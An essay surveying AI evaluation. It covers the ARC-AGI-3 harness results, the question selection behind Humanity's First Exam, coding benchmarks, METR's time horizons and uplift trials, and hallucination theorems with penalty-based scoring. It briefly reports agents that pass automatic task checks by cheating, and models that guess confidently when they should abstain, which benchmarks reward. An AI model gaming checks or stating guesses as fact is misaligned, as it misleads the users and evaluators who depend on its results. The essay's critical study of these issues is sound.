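Even an unpublished physics problem resembles published ones. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on less familiar problems, using games that come with no instructions. The player has to work out what each action does and what the goal is, then plan how to reach it. The games need no specialist knowledge, and people have solved all of them.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that switching from the standard harness to the provider's raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9% on games that are not fully public. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The provider's harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress the conversation when it gets too long.

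With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it did. With the provider's harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, even with no reasoning. This suggests that with the standard harness, Astra had more trouble keeping track of what it had already worked out than understanding the games.

Which score to use depends on the question. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, uses the standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. But people don't forget their earlier reasoning after every move in a game, so the provider's harness may be closer to the human conditions. It is also closer to how customers use the model. Scores from the two harnesses shouldn't be compared with each other, but OpenAI's announcement puts Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for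 GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and a footnote about a changed harness applies only to Astra. Astra's 62.7% is probably the fairer comparison, and it is still about twice Opus 5's score.

ARC Prize also counted the actions a player needs, as a sign of how quickly they learn a new game. Before launching the test, it had about 500 members of the public play the games, without selecting them for puzzle skill. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. With the provider's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that even after models learned to solve the games, they would need many more actions than people.

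Astra did this partly by inventing a shorthand. In one game, it wrote a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a series of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In a separate test that allowed it to run programs, it wrote software for each game, such as a maze solver that it later extended to handle moving guards. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize doesn't treat that test as a direct comparison with people.

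These results are hard to reconcile with von Werra's claim that models show no notable signs of generalisation. Developers can practise on the public games and build others like them, so Astra may well have been familiar with the format. It still had to work out the rules of each new game, and it did so with fewer actions than most people. However, the baseline is the median human player, and a system has to beat the best players to be superhuman in the strict sense.

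ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it doesn't claim that Astra has reached this. The games have a narrow format and fixed rules. An action always has the same effect in the same situation, and a player has either completed a level or not. Someone starting a business or raising a child has to deal with surprises and often has to decide what counts as success.

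### Easy questions that models get wrong

Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam out of questions that should be easy. They started with AI mistakes that people had shared on social media and sorted them into 23 basic skills, such as counting objects and putting things in order. They then wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one of five models failed at least once in four tries. They also wrote variants of each question, changing details such as names or colours, and again kept only those that a model failed.

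This gave them 315 families of five related prompts. They removed 64 families because fewer than three out of four people had solved the original question, and another 115 because of problems such as ambiguous wording, unclear pictures or wrong answers in the key. They then dropped one variant from each of the remaining 136 families, which left 544 prompts.

The five leading models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to get all four prompts in a family right four times each. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this consistency measure, at 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind it on a single try and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

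We should expect such a drop even from a very accurate system. If a model has a 99% chance of being right on each try, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all sixteen tries right only 85% of the time. By the same calculation, a person who is right 90.8% of the time, as the volunteers were on the original questions, would get all sixteen right about 21% of the time. Real mistakes aren't independent, and people might do better if they tried the same question again. But the test is no evidence that the leading models are less consistent than an ordinary person. The 90.8% also overstates people's accuracy, because Kelly and colleagues had removed the questions that people most often got wrong. On all 315 original questions, the volunteers were right 80.3% of the time.

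People and models make quite different mistakes. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture and miscounting objects, and many answers were off by just one. More reasoning did little to correct misread pictures. When Gemini 4 Carbon used high instead of low reasoning effort, its consistency rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

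Other tests point to the same weakness. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, models got between 4.6% and 27.5% of the counting questions right, and accuracy on these stayed low even in models that did better overall. *TuringSpace* (2026) used interactive puzzles like the ones websites use to block bots, and traced 57.1% of the leading models' failures to misreading the screen. In one case, a model tried to straighten a crooked photo, checked it, judged it level and submitted it while it was still three degrees off.

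#### What choosing failures does to the result

Selecting questions that models had failed makes models look worse than they are on easy questions in general, so scores on those questions don't measure how often models fail on easy ones. Suppose a model gets 99% of 10,000 easy questions right, and someone builds a test from the 100 it got wrong. If the model always makes the same mistakes, it will score zero. An equally good model with different weaknesses might score 99%.

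The filter also let in questions that models almost always get right. Five models each tried a question four times. If each try had a 99% chance of success, at least one of the twenty would fail about 18% of the time, and that one failure could put the question in the exam. This may partly explain why the newer models, most of which came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions, scored so high.

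Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, removed questions that the models of the time could answer. Those models were therefore bound to score badly, and their low scores were weak evidence of how they would do on expert questions chosen in another way. TheoPhysEval kept problems whether or not AI could solve them, so its 98% score is easier to interpret.

The choice of questions can also affect how models rank. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an upgrade released on November 9. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model first out of 74 on an index that combines several tests, but it came ninth out of 18 on Humanity's First Exam. Both rankings could be right, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that expose particular weaknesses, especially visual ones, which an index built from other tests may hardly measure.

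### From a test score to a job

We usually care about a test because of what else the person who passes it can do. Most people who can explain contract law in an exam can also read a clock, notice that a page is missing and remember what a client said yesterday, so the bar exam doesn't need to test those things. A model's abilities don't come in the same combinations. Kelly and colleagues found that models tended to do best at the skills people found hardest. The volunteers did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while counting objects was among the easiest skills for people and the hardest for models. A high score on a difficult exam is therefore much weaker evidence that a model can do the easy parts of the job than that a person can.

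The underlying issue is construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that people want to know whether a system can do mathematics, rather than how it scores on a particular benchmark, because that ability determines whether it can do their taxes or teach their children. Combining many tests should make the flaws of any one matter less, but Kearns found that the usual statistical method for extracting general abilities from many scores mostly recovers model size. Larger models do better on nearly everything, which makes separate abilities look like one.

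Even a valid test may cover only a small part of a job. Martínez notes that the Uniform Bar Exam isn't about the law of any particular state, and that lawyers don't spend their days answering multiple-choice questions. In physics, Chandra and colleagues explain that a well-defined calculation comes late in the research process, after someone has found a question worth asking and turned it into something that can be calculated. Their impression from experience, which they haven't measured, is that current agents tend to suggest uninteresting problems and aren't good at switching to a simpler one when the original proves too hard. In a passage quoted in the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, the exam's creators wrote that a high score would show expert-level performance on "closed-ended, verifiable questions", but wouldn't by itself suggest that a system could do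 research on its own.

A claim about all human tasks is even harder to support with test scores. Suppose a system beat the best human at every one of 500 tasks drawn at random from everything people do. That result would give 95% confidence that the system falls short on less than about 0.6% of all tasks. If there are 10,000 kinds of task, it could still fall short on about 60 of them. No exam samples tasks at random, because examiners need questions they can mark.

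One task is enough to refute the claim, though, even if researchers found it by looking for failures. Humanity's First Exam comes close to providing one. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although they rarely failed the other three. The volunteers answered only the original questions, so we don't know for certain that people would do better on that variant. Counting objects in pictures is another good candidate, if people can reliably count the objects that models miscount.

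## Coding, from short programs to week-long tasks

Foundation models have had the best chance of outperforming people at programming, compared with other professional work. They can learn from the millions of projects programmers have put online, and developers can use automatic tests to reward them for code that works. Tests also help after training, because a model can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again within a minute. Someone who drafts a school policy may wait years to see whether it worked. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, though extra attempts are most useful when there is a way to check which one succeeded.

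If models still fall short of good programmers, we should generally expect them to fall short in fields with less data and slower feedback too. We could infer much less about those fields from success at coding.

### Passing tests and writing code worth keeping

HumanEval, an early coding test that OpenAI published in 2021, has 164 short Python exercises, such as checking whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. OpenAI's Codex model solved 29% of them on its first try. SWE-bench followed in 2023 with 2,294 real problems that people had reported in 12 open-source projects. A model had to find the relevant code in a large project and change it to pass the tests written for the human fix. The best model solved about 2% at first, but within two years the leading models were solving about three-quarters of a subset that programmers had checked for fairness.

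Those scores made the models look better than they were. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, asked the maintainers of such projects to review model-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), the maintainers rejected half of them for poor code quality or for ignoring the project's conventions. Maintainers also reject some human work, so the models may not be to blame for every rejection.

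FrontierCode uses this stricter standard by judging whether a maintainer would merge the change into the project. Suppose a calendar app shows the wrong day to users in Japan. A programmer could add nine hours on the one page where someone noticed the mistake, and that page's test would pass. A maintainer would probably reject the fix, because other pages would still show the wrong day and the next programmer would have to work around the odd code. OpenAI's instructions to Astra for FrontierCode suggest what the standard involves: avoid unrelated cleanup and needless complexity, reuse existing code and follow the project's conventions.

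Terminal-Bench is closer to a test of whether the job gets done. It gives an agent a command line and a task to finish there, such as setting up a server. OpenAI published these scores in September 2026:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | FrontierCode 1.1 Extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 53.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 47.5% | 60.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 50.9% | 63.6% |
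| Claude Fable 5 | 44.5% | 53.5% | 64.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 53.4% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.1% | 43.6% | 56.3% |

These scores predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the best models of December 2026 may do better. Neither benchmark was close to its maximum in September, unlike the hardest mathematics tests. The FrontierCode figures are scores, so 53% doesn't necessarily mean that maintainers would merge 53% of the changes.

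Progress on one benchmark didn't always carry over to another. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the Terminal-Bench score rose by 11.3 points, while the main FrontierCode score fell by 2.6. Gemini 3.8 Flash was 38.8 points behind Astra on Terminal-Bench but only 0.3 points behind on DeepSWE, another coding test. Combining several benchmarks gives another ranking. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra by 167 to 164 on Epoch AI's software engineering index.

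OpenAI's table compares models only with each other. A score of 58% could be far above or far below what a good programmer would get on the same tasks, so it can't show whether a model is superhuman.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates time horizons.

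METR first measures how long tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity take people. It pays professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Each task has a clear goal and an automatic check. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task.

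In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined the 228 tasks that METR introduced in January 2026. Most had about four human attempts, but METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs that got past the automatic check by cheating. The third step is to fit a logistic curve to the results, which turns the length of a task into a probability of success:

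ln[p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and p is the model's chance of completing it. A higher α means a more capable model, and β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is the length at which α = β log₂ t, or t = 2^(α/β).

*tdko's Shortform* (2025), a series of forum comments, reports that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. A logistic curve through those two points has a β of about 0.56. It gives GPT-5 an 86% chance of completing a 15-minute task, 66% for a one-hour task and 26% for an eight-hour task.

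A model with a 50% chance of success overall can still be consistent on individual tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which kinds of task GPT-5 could do would therefore get much more reliable help from it than the 50% suggests.

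The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. A two-hour task is one that takes a new employee or an outside contractor two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A long horizon also doesn't mean that a model is better than people at tasks of that length. METR calculates a task's length from successful human attempts only, but people also fail, probably more often on long tasks. To show that a model is superhuman at programming, researchers would have to compare its success rate and the quality of its work with those of the best programmers on the same tasks.

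### What a 50% horizon implies about reliability

Most employers would want a system that succeeds more than half the time. The simplest way to convert a 50% horizon into a more demanding one is to assume that a model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work. With a 40-hour horizon, its chance of completing a task of t hours is then

p = 0.5^(t/40)

A model with a 50% chance of completing a task that takes 40 hours, or a week of work, would have an 80% chance of completing a 12.9-hour task and would reach 99% only on tasks of about 35 minutes or less.

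Measured 80% horizons can be even shorter than this. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, whereas a constant failure rate would have made it 44. If a model with a 40-hour horizon had a curve as flat as GPT-5's, its horizon would be about 7 hours at 80% and 9 minutes at 99%. The curve is flatter than a constant failure rate would produce because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty. The model fails some short tasks every time and completes some long ones easily.

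This comparison is less reliable than it looks, because METR derives the 80% and 50% horizons from the same curve, which has only two adjustable parameters. METR (2026) points out that if a model gets better at long tasks it usually fails, the curve can flatten and the model's 80% horizon can fall, even though it hasn't got worse at anything.

Other data doesn't settle which curve is right. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted a constant-failure-rate curve and METR's logistic curve to models' results on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The two curves ranked the models almost identically and gave horizons of roughly the same size.

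METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. If 1% of the tasks had a faulty check, even a perfect programmer could barely score 99%.

### Week-long tasks and tasks that need judgement

GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, GPT-4 had one of about four minutes in 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR (2026) found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. For more recent models, it doubled about every four months.

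By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November 2026 METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using tasks that should take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. The best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes these figures from the news site The Information. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

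At that rate, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold if it doubled every seven months. But the week-long figure is much less certain than the early ones, because most of the human times behind it are estimates. If the experts who made them tend to overestimate the time long tasks take by a factor of two, the true horizon is closer to half a week.

METR also gave models tasks that depend on judgement, where no program can check the result. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers rated. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

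Models appear to have improved at designing evaluations within a year, but they haven't yet produced one that METR's researchers want. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also states that Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Neither Newsroom America nor Faisal explains where METR set the bar. Faisal treats the rating as a sign of promise, not of a design that METR could use, and on that reading it is compatible with the staff's judgment.

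This is still limited evidence about judgement in general, because METR has only a few such tasks and its researchers have high and rather particular standards for evaluations. It would help to know how many proposals from human researchers the same staff would call useful. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that tasks of this kind are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects that it will remain difficult to tell how fast models are improving at them.

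#### Shorter horizons inside the companies

In the same week as METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees give them than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the size of this gap. According to Faisal, he puts the horizon on real work at 80% reliability at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Based on METR's chart, the same models would have horizons of about nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also calculates that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than would be expected from the chart.

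Naam inferred the longer horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. METR didn't measure them directly, so part of the gap could come from the conversion. Naam also responds to the objection that some of the tasks were impossible. Impossible tasks could greatly shorten the horizon at 80% reliability. For example, if a model has a constant failure rate and a 40-hour horizon, and 15% of the tasks its users assign are impossible, it has to complete about 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon then falls from 12.9 hours to 3.5. If 19% are impossible, it falls to 43 minutes.

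The model would be equally good at programming in all three cases, so Naam's ratios don't measure how much worse models are at real work. But the difference is large enough that a week-long horizon on METR's tasks doesn't show that a model can do an employee's work for a week.

### How well the time horizons hold up

METR's formula assumes that doubling the length of a task makes it harder by the same amount, whether it grows from two minutes to four or from ten hours to twenty. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve that could rise quickly in some places and slowly in others:

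ln[p / (1 − p)] = α − β f(log₂ t)

The function f converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI, and it is the same for every system. A more detailed version also allows each task to be easier or harder than its length suggests, and accounts for similar results on related tasks.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI than shorter ones. A model therefore needs to improve much less to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When Nguyen and Fithian held back part of the data and predicted it from the rest, their curves were more accurate than METR's.

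Their finding means that some of the apparent progress after GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes, came from crossing a range where small improvements produce large jumps in the horizon. But models had passed 30 minutes by 2025, so the flat part of the curve can't explain the growth from two hours to twelve, or from twelve to a working week. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the growth has been exponential, and the statistical method didn't build that trend into the results, because it doesn't use release dates to fit the curves.

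The human times are another source of error, because METR treats each task's length as if it were known exactly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post by ErnestScribbler (2026) on the forum LessWrong, repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included, which made the confidence intervals 14% wider. The error would be larger if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals. If that bias were as large as the usual difference between two people, it would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so the true horizon behind an estimate of 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

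METR also leaves out failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes. If three people finish a task in five hours and a fourth gives up after ten, METR counts it as a five-hour task, although it is evidently harder than one that all four finish in five hours. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, so in this respect METR's published figures are too low.

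The doubling time changed by less than 10% in each of these tests. This is because if every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, but the number of months between doublings stays the same. Only an error that differs between short and long tasks can change the trend. METR may have introduced such an error by giving its hardest tasks to its strongest people, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises and the public data can't rule out. The long tasks would then seem shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the horizons of recent models would be too low.

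In March, METR (2026) fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. When a model succeeds at nearly every task in the test, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

The trend is well supported for past progress, at least on software tasks that a program can check, but it is a weaker basis for forecasts. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another online analysis, fitted four reasonable growth curves to the data about equally well, but the curves gave very different forecasts. Even assuming exponential growth, forecasts depend on the doubling time. Going from a 40-hour horizon to a working year of 2,000 hours would take about 20 months if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, and more than three years if it doubled every seven.

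### Whether AI makes programmers faster

In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial to measure how much AI tools helped experienced programmers with their normal work. Sixteen open-source developers listed 246 tasks, of about two hours each, in large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

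Early-2025 AI tools slowed the developers down by 19%, though they had expected AI to reduce their working time by 24% and still believed after the trial that it had reduced it by 20%. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports the slowdown alongside the rapid growth in time horizons. The trial showed that people can be badly wrong about how much time a tool saves them, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask them. It was small and covered people who knew their projects unusually well, so it didn't show that AI slowed down programmers in general.

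Strong benchmark results and a slowdown can both be real because a benchmark doesn't count the human time that goes into using a model. Suppose a developer needs 60 minutes to do a task alone. Explaining it to the model and waiting takes 10 minutes, checking the result takes another 15, and if the result is bad the developer starts again from nothing. The expected time with AI is

25 + (1 − p) × 60 minutes

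where p is the chance that the model's work is good enough to keep. At p = 50% this comes to 55 minutes, a small saving. At 30% it is 67 minutes, which is slower than working alone. At 90% it is 31 minutes, almost twice as fast.

The developers' experience made it harder for AI to help. If they knew the code so well that they could do the task in 20 minutes, using the model could slow them down even if it never failed. METR's time horizons, by contrast, are based on how long tasks take a newcomer, who might need two hours for the same change. The developers also had to meet their projects' standards, and a change that passes its tests may still need a lot of editing. In other work, METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole instead of by an automatic check.

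The same calculation suggests that the effect of AI could change quickly as models improve, and it apparently has. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December 2025 to February 2026, describes a follow-up in which newer models appeared to speed developers up materially. However, METR no longer considers the method reliable. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI, so the true gain was probably larger than the raw data suggests. Many developers had also started running several agents at once. If someone finishes three tasks in the same hour, timing each one separately misses most of the benefit.

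METR has since tried giving every participant the same task, which avoids the problem of missing tasks. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

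This pilot tested only one task, and that task suits AI well because a script's running time is easy to measure. The pilot compared two models with each other, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI. But it does show that a newer model can save people a lot of time on a well-defined task, even when they have to direct it and check its work.

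## Hallucination and the limits it sets

People need time to check a model's work because its false statements usually look just like its true ones. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research with invented cases they had believed were real.

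Many people think hallucinations are inevitable, which may seem to imply that foundation models can't outperform people at every task. Reliability is part of the task when a pharmacist checks a dose or a lawyer cites a precedent. According to this argument, a system that sometimes confidently states falsehoods fails at such tasks.

A system that sometimes makes confident mistakes could still outperform the best pharmacists and lawyers, who make them too. To rule out superhuman performance across all tasks, someone would have to show that on at least one task, models will always make such mistakes more often than the best people do. The mathematical results on hallucination don't show this, although they explain a lot about where the mistakes come from.

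### Why pretraining leads to false statements

Kalai and Vempala studied arbitrary facts, which don't follow from any rule or pattern, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" predicts well, because people often write about tuna sandwiches. But if a model writes whole sentences about who ate what, where and when, nearly all will be false, however realistic they sound, because most combinations of person, food, place and day never happened.

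Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated language model hallucinates about arbitrary facts at a rate close to, or above, the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes a language model towards something similar, because the model's loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often things occur in the text.

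For example, suppose a training set contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't include that birthday. A new mention from the same source is like the one we removed, so there is about a 20% chance that the model hasn't seen that birthday. A calibrated model must therefore put about 20% of its probability on birthdays that weren't in its training data. It can't work out the right dates, and each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one, so almost all of that 20% goes to false statements, even if the training data contains no mistakes.

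Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". Let s be the share of training examples that are the only mention of their fact, N the number of examples, and δ a measure of how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

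If s is 20%, a perfectly calibrated model with a billion examples has an error rate of at least 18.9%, so "at least 20%" is a fair summary for very large training sets. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum is only 7.7%. The guaranteed minimum can't be much above 20%, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is about 20%. These rates are averages over questions that come up as often as they do in the training data. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, and the errors are about people whose birthdays the data doesn't contain.

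The paper's main theorem covers mistakes of every kind, by comparing writing with sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training data's source and half of them false ones chosen at random. Any language model can sort this pile. We label a statement true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements, and false otherwise. With |V| as the number of possible true statements,

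error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof divides sorting mistakes into two kinds. Some are false statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes each of them at least that often. The others are true statements with a probability below 1/|E|. A calibrated model gives low-probability statements about the same total probability as they have in the data's source. True statements can't account for much of this total, because there are few of them and each has a low probability, so most of it goes to false ones. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the pile.

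If a calibrated model misclassifies 10% of a mix of true and false statements, and there are far more possible falsehoods than truths, at least about 20% of what it writes will be false. So anything that makes true and false statements hard to tell apart also causes hallucinations. There can be no pattern to learn, as with birthdays, or the model may be too weak to use a pattern that exists. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model receives the word as tokens instead of letters, which makes counting harder. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

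### What the theorems don't cover

Neither theorem shows that a model must make mistakes about systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger. A model can learn the rule and apply it to numbers it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala also found no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear many times in its training data. This does not explain why models have often invented titles of books and articles, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, because most real titles appear in many catalogues and reference lists. They suggest that those models may have had too little capacity to store so many facts.

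The theorems also apply only to calibrated models. Pretraining produces calibration, but later training can change it. Kalai and colleagues therefore write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". They describe a simple system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would not model how people write, but it shows that hallucination is not mathematically inevitable in a useful system.

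Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one doesn't know, as people do when asked for a stranger's birthday. People can't work out an arbitrary fact any better than a model can. If they do better on such questions, it's because they admit they don't know or look up the answer. Developers can give a model the same options through later training and tools. The theorems count against claim 1, that pretraining alone suffices, but hardly against the other three.

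Kalai and Vempala also simplify reality by assuming that each document contains at most one arbitrary fact and that the training data has no errors. Errors in real data should make hallucination worse, but Kalai and Vempala concede that other features of the real world, such as several facts in one document, might make it rarer.

### Why models guess instead of abstaining

Even if later training can teach a model to abstain, models still hallucinate after it. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way people score tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering and none by abstaining, so it scores best by always guessing.

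Suppose two models take a multiple-choice test of 100 questions with four options each. Both know 60 of the answers. One abstains from the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses and scores about 70, but gives about 30 false answers. A developer who chose between them by score would choose the one that hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

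Their remedy is to take points off for mistakes and to tell the model how many. The instructions for a question would name a threshold t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and zero for abstaining. Answering then pays on average only if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So the model should answer exactly when its confidence exceeds the threshold t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points for 90%. On average, a model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points by answering at the 75% threshold and loses 1 point at 90%.

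Some exams for people have worked like this, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the rule in the main benchmarks, because a developer has little reason to improve a score on a separate hallucination test if it means losing points everywhere else. Search doesn't remove the problem, because right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing conclusive.

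This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Developers don't have to reward their models the way public benchmarks do. The remedy also works only if a model has some usable sign of how likely it is to be right.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for such a sign inside ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They included questions that nobody could answer from the information given, such as questions about a passage that lacked the answer. Before a model wrote anything, they compared its scores for the most likely first word of an answer and the most likely first word of an abstention. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answer score minus the abstention score was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time. Yet the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

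Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small set of components, typically about 5% of a model's total. Earlier layers increased the tendency to answer, and later ones countered it, often too weakly. A small add-on trained on these components' activity made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models alone, and it wrongly abstained less than half as often. These models evidently failed to use information they already had. But 81% is far from perfect, and a model may find it easier to recognise that a passage lacks an answer than that its own memory is wrong.

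### How often leading models state falsehoods

AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures both what a model knows and how often it gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The questions are meant to be ones only an expert could answer. Models can't use search or other tools, and are told to answer only if confident.

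One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place, in millions of British thermal units per ton. The answer 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. From these four categories, Artificial Analysis calculates three figures:

- accuracy = correct answers / all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect answers / all questions without a correct answer
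- net score = 100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) / all questions

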